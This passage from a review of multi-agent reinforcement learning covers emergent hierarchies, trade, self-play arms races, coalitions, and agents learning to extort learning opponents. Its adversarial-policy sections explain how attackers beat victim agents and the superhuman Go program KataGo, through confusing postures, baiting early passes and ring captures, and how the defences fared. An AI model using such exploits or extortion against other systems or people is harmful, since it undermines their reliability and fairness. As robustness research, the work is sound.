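A pair settles into fixed roles because each agent's better move depends on how often the other plays hawk. If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p on average, and dove earns −2p. Hawk is better only if p is below 5/13, or about 38%. If one agent plays hawk more often than that, the other learns to yield, which makes hawk still more rewarding for the first. A small random difference grows until one agent always attacks and the other always yields.

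The payoffs favour this outcome because a dominant agent and its subordinate earn 3 points between them per round, while two doves earn nothing. The two agents could share the 3 points fairly by taking turns, but an agent that sees only its opponent's number cannot tell whose turn it is.

Rachum and colleagues count one agent as dominant over another if, in their rounds together, its share of hawk choices exceeds the other's by more than 0.55. Six agents form 15 pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. The 300 populations settled into 248 of these. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The other 231 were linear, meaning the agents can be ranked so that each dominates all those below it.

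If every pair had settled its relationship by a coin toss, only about 7 of the 300 populations would have been linear. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) gives the probability that a random pattern among n animals is linear as n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). For n = 6, that is 720/32,768, or 2.2%.

However, which agent got which rank does look random. If each of the 17 cyclic patterns occurred once, the other 283 populations were linear. Picking at random from the 720 possible rankings 283 times would give about 234 different rankings, and the experiment produced 231.

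So the ranks are arbitrary, but the pairs do not settle independently, probably because each agent uses one network for all its opponents. An agent that learns to play hawk against one opponent becomes somewhat more likely to play hawk against the rest. This resembles the winner effect in biology, which *Game theory in biology* defines as a greater tendency to win against new opponents after a win. *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, which models animals that learn dominance by reinforcement, treats generalising from one opponent to others as important for this effect. Rachum and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to give each agent a separate network for each opponent, which should produce many more cycles if the explanation is right.

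They tested whether agents need to recognise each other. In some populations they replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a set share of episodes, from 0 to 100%. The more often they did this, the smaller the differences in aggression within pairs became, since an agent that cannot tell a superior from a subordinate cannot treat them differently.

Another experiment moved trained agents into new groups. When two of these veterans joined four untrained agents, 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the veterans' old hierarchy in the median case, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is partly because a veteran that used to dominate agent number 4 plays hawk against whichever newcomer has that number, and the newcomer gets −10 if it plays hawk too, but only −2 if it yields.

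Generalisation may also explain why relationships between newcomers often match the old order, even though the veterans never show two newcomers how to treat each other. A newcomer learns to play hawk when the veterans yield to it, and may then do the same with other newcomers. If newcomers reproduced the old order whenever a veteran ranked between them, and otherwise settled their relationship at random, 75% of their relationships would match on average, which is close to the observed figure.

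The comparison with animals is weaker evidence. Rachum and colleagues plotted the aggression of agents at each rank beside data from 14 groups of four hens, and in both cases individuals tended to keep their positions. They also compared groups of twelve agents with groups of twelve mice, and in both, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. But they had chosen the agents' learning rate to make the two as similar as possible, so the match is weak evidence.

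Hens also remove cycles more reliably than the artificial populations do. According to Chase and Lindquist, 15 of the 56 possible trios in 14 groups of hens formed a cycle during two days of observation, and all but one of those cycles later broke up. The median cycle lasted about two minutes, compared with 49 minutes for a trio without one. In the artificial populations, the 17 cyclic patterns were still present when training ended.

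The agents are more useful for studying why linear hierarchies form, which is hard to settle with animals. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* describes two explanations, that individuals differ beforehand, for example in size, or that the hierarchy emerges from their encounters. If prior differences were the only cause, the many animals of nearly equal strength should often form dominance cycles. The agents in Chicken were equally strong and still seldom formed cycles, so encounters alone can produce a linear order.

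Encounters matter in animals too. Chase and Lindquist describe an experiment in which researchers split up groups of four cichlid fish for two weeks, long enough for the fish to forget each other, and then reunited them. A different hierarchy formed in 73% of the groups. According to *The centennial of the pecking order*, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who first described pecking orders in chickens, noted in 1922 that luck or a moment's courage often decides a relationship.

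### Paying off a troublemaker

Agents can also learn to give way when none of them has a weapon. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents forage on a grid with fruit in the left corners and greens in the right. An agent earns 0.1 per step for eating one kind of food and 1 for eating both together. Days and nights last 24 steps each, and in the dark an agent loses up to 10 points per step unless it stays near a central campfire. Most agents therefore visit one patch a day and arrive at the fire with only one kind of food. They can trade or steal only by dropping half a unit of food on their square or picking up what lies there.

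For tens of thousands of training iterations, the agents waited through the nights without exchanging anything. Then, in four of five trials, they formed two pairs that traded. Partners stood on neighbouring squares, each dropped half a unit, and they swapped places, which gave each agent time to take back its offer if the other did not reciprocate. Garbus and Pollack took control of an agent and failed every time they tried to cheat its usual partner, but when they tried to steal from a pair as an outsider, they succeeded with seven of the eight pairs.

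In the fifth trial, the pink agent had a patch of greens to itself, while blue and orange shared a patch of fruit. Purple collected both kinds of food and had little need to trade. At the campfire, pink dropped some greens and walked towards blue. Orange went to collect the greens, which left pink and blue free to trade. This happened in every test run of the trained agents.

To test whether the gift mattered, Garbus and Pollack took control of pink and withheld the gift. Orange then moved onto the squares that the other two needed and got in the way of their trade. Garbus and Pollack compare pink's gift to tolerated theft, a hypothesis about food sharing in which an owner lets others take food because it isn't worth defending. For pink, keeping the greens meant losing a trade. But orange's move also put it within reach of the fruit that blue had dropped, so it may have moved there to get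 the food. The behaviour was also uncommon. It appeared in one of five trials when both foods were equally plentiful, and in one of five and two of five in two sets of trials where one food was more plentiful than the other.

Trade depended on the agents spending the night together. With a maximum night penalty of 3 instead of 10, they stayed out longer to collect both foods, traded less and earned less reward. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they didn't need, but others rarely gave anything in return.

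### Force and learned yielding

We can tell whether an order rests on force or on yielding by what happens after it is established. In the commons game, agents kept tagging each other, and peace kept falling as the harvest recovered. That order rests on force, because the supply lasts only while some agents are out of play. The lone tagger's territory also rests on force, since the agent held it with its beam, though Perolat and colleagues don't report whether the others learned to stay away.

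The hierarchies in Chicken depend on subordinates learning to yield under threat. A subordinate plays dove because it loses 2 points that way and would lose 10 by playing hawk, so the two agents rarely clash once their ranks are clear. *Game theory in biology* describes the same pattern in animals, which can settle conflicts without further fighting once dominance is established. At the campfire, no agent could remove another or take food it was holding, and pink gave way because an undisturbed trade was worth more to it than half a unit of greens.

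## How do agents rewarded for winning learn to harm and exploit opponents?

In Gathering and the commons game, agents can get more food by attacking rivals. In wrestling or Go, agents are rewarded for beating an opponent, so only their methods are surprising. Agents that train against each other find attacks their designers did not foresee, and an agent that trains against a single fixed opponent can learn to beat it without learning to play the game well.

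### Wrestling

Under self-play, an agent's opponent improves as the agent does. A charge that wins matches stops working once the opponent learns to step aside. Each improvement on one side changes what the other side has to learn, even though the rules stay the same. Researchers call this an arms race, by analogy with competing species.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids with 17 powered joints to compete one-on-one in a world with realistic physics. In their wrestling game, Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. If they draw, both get −1,000.

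A humanoid that moves at random falls over long before it can win a match. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents therefore also received a small reward at every step for standing up and staying near the centre of the ring. This reward faded to zero over that period. It gave no credit for hitting the opponent and included a tiny penalty for hard impacts. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a later study of the same agents, reports that training lasted 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

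The humanoids learned to hold a stable fighting stance and to knock each other down with their heads. In a different run, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. Bansal and colleagues don't say when these strategies emerged. The order is clearer in You Shall Not Pass, a game where one humanoid has to stop another from crossing a line. The blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck.

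The Sumo agents learned to fight from competition rather than from the early reward for standing. When Bansal and colleagues kept that reward throughout training, the agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and they lost to agents trained with the reward phased out.

When agents always trained against the latest version of their opponent, one of them tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from earlier versions. In a tournament between humanoid wrestlers, those trained against only the latest opponent won 25% of their matches on average, while those trained against opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%.

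### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a longer arms race in a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, every hider gets 1 point if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps, and for the first 40% the seekers cannot move and nobody scores.

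No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp, yet six strategies appeared in order:

| Strategy | Episodes of training | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on | None beyond the chase |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million | Keeps seekers out |
| Seekers push ramps to the forts and jump in | About 100 million | Breaks the hiders' defence |
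| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area | About 110 million | Takes away the seekers' tool |
| Seekers climb onto a box and "surf" it to the fort | About 380 million | Breaks the defence again |
| Hiders lock all spare boxes before building | Later still | Takes away the remaining tools |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. Agents could surf on boxes because the simulation lets them push themselves along while standing on a box they are gripping, which the designers had not planned. With the standard network, agents took 31.7 billion steps, or 34 hours of computing, to reach the ramp-locking stage.

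The number of stages depended on what the environment contained. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two stages appeared. Baker and colleagues expect no further stages in the full version, because the agents have no useful new ways left to use the objects.

In these six stages, the teams blocked each other but did not attack each other's bodies. The hiders came closer to attacking in a variant where three of them had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. Each pellet eaten gave the seekers 3 points and took 3 from the hiders. After about 70 billion steps, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, and then to wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. An agent in the commons game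 used its beam to guard a territory against rivals, but these hiders found it more effective to imprison their rivals and leave the food unguarded.

### Harm that the rules reward

Head-butting in Sumo shows that agents can discover a way to harm opponents when they have an incentive to. It is weaker evidence of unprompted aggression than tagging in Gathering is, because Sumo's designers rewarded agents for knocking opponents down.

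The imprisoned seekers are a less clear case, and so are some of the ants that Bansal and colleagues trained in a race. Each ant won by reaching the far side first, and some learned to topple their opponent with their legs. These games based rewards on a finish line or on food, and the agents discovered that attacking the opponent's body helped. But they still lost points directly when a rival succeeded, 1,000 for a lost race and 3 for each pellet the rival ate. In Gathering, an agent loses no points when a rival eats an apple, only the chance to eat that apple itself.

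Designers can go further and make harm itself the goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that in a cooperative game, where both players normally do well or badly together, an agent trained to minimise its partner's reward will ruin the game for both of them. This self-sabotage cannot occur in a zero-sum game, because lowering the opponent's reward raises the agent's own.

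### Winning without playing well

Self-play can leave an agent unable to counter strategies that its training partners never tried. Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in Bansal and colleagues' agents by training attackers that only had to beat one particular victim.

They first froze the victim's policy, which made the victim part of the attacker's environment. When the attacker takes action a in state s, the victim picks its own action from a fixed set of probabilities, and the simulation computes the next state from both actions. This turns the two-player game into an ordinary single-agent problem, without the shifting environment that independent learners usually face. The attacker received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw, and had no access to the internals of the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's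 training.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained by self-play. The attacker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues had made this strategy easier by counting any failure to cross the line as a win for the blocker. The original rules gave no points to a blocker that ended the game on the ground.

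The attacker won because its particular posture confused the victim, not just because it lay down. A limp opponent that made no movements won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues confirmed this by hiding the attacker's position from the victim and showing the victim a fixed, typical starting position instead. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, but it did worse against an ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%.

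The method did not work against every victim. A wrestler in humanoid Sumo loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the attacker won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. The method also did badly against ants, perhaps because an ant has fewer joints to form confusing positions with.

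Gleave and colleagues then retrained a runner against its attacker, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner instead of relying on confusing postures.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The wrestling agents were clumsy by human standards, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of exploration in "visits".

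Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a second attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo with about 14% of KataGo's training budget. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched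 program. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

Human amateurs easily beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attacker therefore cannot be winning through general skill at Go. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

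### How the defences have fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had 0.08% of its self-play games start from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the improved program searching with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. In the second defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. In the third, the researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of the usual type of neural network, in case that type caused the weakness.

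| Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Tricking KataGo into giving up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring capture | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Ring capture | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, new attacker | 81% | 512 |
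| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, last attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Ring capture | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that had won 65% of games won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. It concludes that KataGo's defences are still incomplete.

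The nine rounds resembled the arms race in hide-and-seek, but the program gained little general understanding from them. Each defended version learned to beat the attackers it had met, usually in more than 95% of games. It then lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, although human players find these variations no harder. Each new attack took a lot of computing to find, and over the whole series the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Because both types of network had the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

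Training against a varied population helps somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares several ways of doing this in a two-player game. Most of the resulting policies were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new attacker eventually beat every one of them in more than half its games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in games with more than two sides, retraining victims against three known attackers gave poor protection. A defence called PATROL, which works when one attacker faces one victim in a zero-sum game, did not carry over to these games.

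### Exploiting how an opponent learns

The attackers in Go and wrestling exploit a policy that no longer changes. If an opponent is still learning, its rival can also exploit it by influencing what it learns.

Researchers in this area call independent learners "naive". Let φ stand for the settings of such a learner's policy and ψ for those of its opponent's. If R(φ, ψ) is the learner's expected reward, each update moves φ a small step α in the direction that raises R fastest:

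φ ← φ + α ∇R(φ, ψ)

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which changes one term:

φ ← φ + α ∇R(φ, ψ + Δψ)

Here Δψ is the opponent's next update. It depends on φ because the opponent learns from what the agent does. The agent therefore favours changes that push this update in a useful direction. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that LOLA is limited because it needs access to the opponent's learning rule, looks only a step or so ahead, and assumes the opponent is naive even when it is another LOLA agent. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. Each "move" is the choice of a policy for a whole episode, after which the opponent updates. The M-FOS agent learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns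 it the most reward over 100 updates, without being told how the opponent learns.

### Extortion, with numbers

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. In 2012, Press and Dyson proved that one player in this game can use a fixed strategy, called extortion, that links the two players' scores in the first player's favour. The second player still does best by cooperating, but most of the benefit goes to the first.

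This invented example uses the payoffs from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 1 point, and the other player gains 2.

Suppose the extorter never cooperates after its opponent has defected, and cooperates with a probability of 80% after its opponent has cooperated. If the opponent cooperates in a share q of rounds, the extorter cooperates in 0.8q of them. The opponent then averages 2 × 0.8q − q = 0.6q points per round, and the extorter averages 2q − 0.8q = 1.2q:

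| Opponent cooperates in | Opponent's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Half the rounds | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All rounds | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The extorter always gets twice as much as its opponent. A naive learner can raise its score only by cooperating more, so it ends up always cooperating. It then gets 0.6 points per round and the extorter gets 1.2, whereas each would get 1 if both always cooperated. The learner could do better by refusing to cooperate until the extorter offered fairer terms, but it would have to recognise that the extorter's policy can change.

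M-FOS learned to extort naive learners without being given the strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as an independent rediscovery of a strategy that theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS began with tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, which taught the learner to cooperate. Once the learner cooperated consistently, M-FOS alternated between extortion and plain defection, earning more than it would have from mutual cooperation. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

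This is better evidence of unprompted exploitation than Sumo, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum and the shaper earned nothing for its opponent's losses. It exploited the learner because doing so earned it more points, much as agents in Gathering tagged rivals to get more apples. However, the researchers set up a one-sided contest in which only the shaper could plan across its opponent's updates. Whether the result counts as harm also depends on the baseline. In the example, the learner gets 0.4 points less per round than under fair cooperation, but 0.6 more than if both players defected.

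### When two shapers meet

Two extorters with fixed strategies would do badly against each other. Under the 80% rule, each would cooperate with 80% probability in the round after both cooperate, 64% in the next, and so on towards zero. Extorters that keep learning can do better, because each faces an opponent that rewards it for cooperating more.

Lu and colleagues found that two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate if they first played only against naive learners and then gradually played more against each other. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because training two shapers together was otherwise unstable and depended heavily on its starting point.

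In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue that playing against naive learners teaches an agent to extort, which moves it away from constant defection. In their account, agents also need to play against other shapers, meaning agents that influence how their opponents learn, because shapers push each other to cooperate more and so turn extortion into cooperation. Their method also led to cooperation in a more complex social dilemma where agents had to coordinate their actions over time.

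Weis and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, showed in 2026 that agents can learn to cooperate without any special shaping method. Their agents remember the current 100-round game and can adjust to an opponent during it. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed, randomly chosen strategy, and had to infer from the opponent's moves which kind they faced. Across ten runs, the agents came to cooperate with each other.

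To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response to each during a game. They then stopped training it and trained a new agent against it, which learned to exploit the way the first agent adapted during a game. With one of the two learning methods, the new agent earned about 1.25 points per round, above the 1 point for mutual cooperation, but with the other it earned only about 0.9. Weis and colleagues then paired two of these extorters and let both keep learning, and both became more cooperative.

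This cooperation is easily lost. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against other learners, or if they received information about their opponent at the start instead of having to infer it. With the learning method that had produced the stronger extorter, pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defecting.

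## Why do selfish learners fail to form coalitions, and what helps them?

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has only one possible partner. With three players, an agent also has to choose whom to side with, and the player left out has an incentive to lure one of the others away. Independent learners usually fail to form coalitions in this setting. They have succeeded when they could make binding agreements, or when they were trained with a method in which agents share rewards at random without knowing exactly with whom. Without such help, the closest result to a coalition comes from recent experiments on prices.

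### Dividing a prize by majority

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can divide 1 unit of reward in any way that two of them accept. An equal split gives each agent 1/3. A and B can do better by taking 0.5 each and leaving C with nothing. C can then offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both of them. Now A has nothing, so A can offer C 0.5 and keep 0.5, and so on.

When three agents divide one unit and any two of them can take all of it, every division leaves some pair able to gain by breaking away. Each agent belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the shares of the three pairs add up to 2 units. At least one pair therefore holds 2/3 or less and would gain by taking the whole unit. This means the game has an empty "core", the game theory term for the set of divisions from which no group can gain by breaking away, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nucleolus Credit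 Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

A larger agent is not necessarily in a stronger position. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern without the third, so the smallest party is in as strong a position as the larger two.

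The Shapley value measures this kind of power. If agents join a group one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. In the parliament, the second party to arrive always does this, and each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

### The alliance dilemma

If one player in a three-player zero-sum game sticks to a fixed policy, the other two are in effect playing a two-player game with each other. Hughes and colleagues say the three-player game contains an alliance dilemma if this two-player game is a social dilemma. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of 1,000 three-player games with random payoffs.

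Two small games, Matching and Odd One Out, illustrate this. In both, three players each choose action A or B, and 1 unit of reward is divided according to their choices. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, one player has chosen differently from the other two. In Matching, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each, while in Odd One Out that player gets the whole unit.

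Suppose the third player always chooses A. The other two then face these payoffs:

| Payoff to an ally | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperate) | 1/2 (both choose B) | 1/3 (both choose A) |
| P (both defect) | 1/3 (both choose A) | 0 (both choose B) |
| S (cooperates with a defector) | 0 | 0 |
| T (defects against a cooperator) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Greed (T − R) | 0 | 2/3 |
| Fear (P − S) | 1/3 | 0 |

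In Matching, the pair does best if both choose B, which leaves the third player with nothing. But for each ally, choosing A is never worse. If its partner chooses B, it gets 1/2 whichever it chooses, but if its partner chooses A, it gets 1/3 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B. So even an agent that trusts its partner completely gains nothing by choosing B.

In Odd One Out, the obstacle is greed. Each ally wants to be the only one to choose B, but if both choose it, the third player's A is the odd one out and wins. Taking turns would give the allies 1/2 each on average, but they would need a way to agree on whose turn it is. Suppose they have none, and each matches the third player's A with the same probability x. An ally gets 1/3 if both choose A, which has probability x², and 1 if it alone chooses B, which has probability x(1 − x). Its average payoff is

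x²/3 + x(1 − x) = x − (2/3)x²

This is highest when 1 − (4/3)x = 0, or x = 3/4. Each ally then gets 3/4 − 3/8 = 3/8, and the third player gets the remaining 1/4.

That is only slightly better than an equal three-way split, and it does not last. Against a partner that chooses A three times in four, an agent averages 3/4 by always choosing B and only 1/4 by always choosing A. Each ally therefore has a reason to choose B more often, and if both always choose B, the third player takes everything.

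These calculations assume that the third player never reacts, but one that learns can make an alliance even harder to maintain. In Matching, for example, it could undo the alliance by switching to B itself. When Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary learners on small games of this kind, the learners failed to form alliances.

### Gifting

Hughes and colleagues also built a longer game called Gifting, a toy model of economic competition. Each of three players starts with chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. When the players have used up their own chips, whoever holds the most chips from others wins 1 unit, and players who tie share it.

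Suppose three players have one chip each, and the third discards its chip. If the other two give each other their chips, they get 1/2 each. If they both discard, nobody holds a chip and all three players get 1/3. If only one of them gives its chip to the other, the giver gets 0 and the receiver gets 1. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with temptation T = 1, reward R = 1/2, punishment P = 1/3 and sucker's payoff S = 0. Both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) give each player a reason to defect.

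Independent learners stopped giving chips away, and their games ended in three-way draws. Early training could explain this. At first, agents give chips away more or less at random. A gift helps the receiver, but it benefits the giver only if the receiver tends to give something back, which an untrained receiver does not. Discarding therefore earns more reward than giving. As gifts become rarer, agents have fewer chances to learn what an exchange is worth.

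When Hughes and colleagues scripted one partner to reciprocate, the learners did learn to give. So they were able to learn the exchange, but had lacked a partner that already responded to what they did. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) describe this work and attribute the difficulty to trust, since an agent that joins forces with another may lose out if its partner breaks away.

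### Contracts

Hughes and colleagues gave agents binding contracts as a substitute for trust. At each step, an agent can offer a contract that names a partner, an action the agent promises to take and an action it wants in return. If two agents make matching offers, the software blocks any action that would break the contract. With these contracts, the learners discovered alliances in Gifting. Two players that exchange chips under contract share the prize, and the player without a contract gets nothing.

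The agents chose whom to sign with and what to promise, so they found the alliances themselves. But the software stopped them from betraying a partner. Once two agents had signed, neither could keep the chip it received and discard its own, so for the length of the contract they were more like a fixed team than a coalition.

Hughes and colleagues then tried contracts that agents could break, but with a punishment for doing so. In the one-chip game above, an ally who betrays its partner raises its own payoff from 1/2 to 1, so a penalty of more than 1/2 would make keeping the promise the better choice.

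However, punishment can teach agents to avoid contracts before they learn to keep them. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so if it signs a contract, it is likely to break it by accident and be punished. Hughes and colleagues therefore forced agents to sign early in training, which gave them the chance to learn what they gain by keeping a contract.

### Negotiating over partners and shares

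Bachrach and colleagues also made agreements binding, but their agents had to negotiate how to divide the reward. In their game Propose-Accept, each of five agents has a weight, usually around 6, and a team needs a total weight of at least 15, so a team usually needs three agents. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a way to share a fixed reward among its members. If all the members accept, they get their shares, the other agents get nothing, and the game ends. If any member declines, either a new round begins or the game ends with no reward for anyone.

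The bargaining rules affect how much each agent gets. Bachrach and colleagues work out how rational players would bargain if the number of rounds were fixed and known. In the last round, an agent that declines an offer gets nothing, so it does better to accept even 1 unit. If the reward is 7 units and a team needs three agents, the last proposer can therefore offer two partners 1 unit each and keep 5. In earlier rounds, an agent can hold out for more because it may get to make the next proposal.

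Each agent learned only from its own rewards, over 500,000 games. The agents' average shares came close to their Shapley values, except when some agents were much more powerful than others. In those cases, the strong agents got less than their Shapley values and the weak ones got more.

Bachrach and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from how the agents learn to negotiate, rather than from difficulty working out how powerful they are. A small network trained directly on Shapley values predicted them well, and the same pattern remained when agents could see these values during the game.

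The learners also did better than simple hand-written programs. A program whose target share was proportional to its weight won 17.8% of the reward on average when it replaced one learner. A program based on Shapley values won 18.5%, and the learner in the same position won 20.3%. Five agents cannot average more than 20% of a single reward, so these figures are approximate at best.

In a second game, Team Patches, agents walk around a grid and form a team by standing on the same coloured patch. Each agent demands a share of the reward, and the game ends when the agents on a patch have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward. Rewards again came close to the Shapley values. But when Bachrach and colleagues started the heaviest agent further from the patches, its share fell considerably, because the weaker agents had time to agree without it.

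These experiments show that selfish learners can choose partners and divide the gains if an agreement ends the game. In the three-agent example, C could offer B 0.6 only because the deal between A and B was still open. If that deal had ended the game, C's offer would have come too late. The board game Diplomacy is a harder test because players can break any promise.

### Training with uncertain friends

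Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, did without contracts and changed the training instead. The method, known as RUSP, works as follows:

1. At the start of each training episode, the software divides the agents into random groups. An agent can also be on its own.
2. Within each group, the software draws random weights that determine how much each agent's reward depends on the others' rewards.
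3. Each agent sees these weights with random noise added. The amount of noise varies, and each agent knows how unreliable its own information is.
4. For the test, the software removes the sharing and the noise, so each agent receives only its own reward.

Sharing rewards gives an agent a stake in its partner's success, much as kinship does among animals. In Baker's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. Suppose Alice's reward is half her own points and half Bob's. If Bob cooperates, she gets (4 − 2)/2 = 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so she does better to cooperate.

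Bob may not know Alice's weights. She has a reason to cooperate with him in some episodes but not in others, so he has to judge by what she does. Baker expected this uncertainty to teach agents to respond to each other's behaviour. It gives them partners that sometimes return a favour, which the learners in Gifting lacked. The mixed pool of opponents that Weis and colleagues used six years later has a similar effect.

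In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, purely selfish training led to constant defection. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with each other when tested with selfish rewards, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never appeared when the agents in a group shared rewards almost equally and saw the reward-sharing weights without noise.

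In a three-agent version, two agents played at a time while the third watched. After watching a program play, an agent was more likely to defect against it if the program was a defector, even though the two had never played each other. Agents trained selfishly, or with sharing but no noise, did not learn this.

### Prisoner's Buddy

Baker designed a game called Prisoner's Buddy to test whether agents would form lasting pairs. In each round, every agent either chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If Alice chooses Bob and he does not choose her, she loses 2 points and he gains 1. An agent that sits out gets nothing for its own choice.

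The payoffs help explain why pairs are hard to start. If Bob chooses Alice, she gets 2 points by choosing him back and 1 by sitting out. If he does not choose her, she loses 2 by choosing him and nothing by sitting out. Choosing Bob is therefore better than sitting out only if he chooses her more than two-thirds of the time. When five players choose at random, he chooses her at most a quarter of the time, so an untrained agent does better by sitting out.

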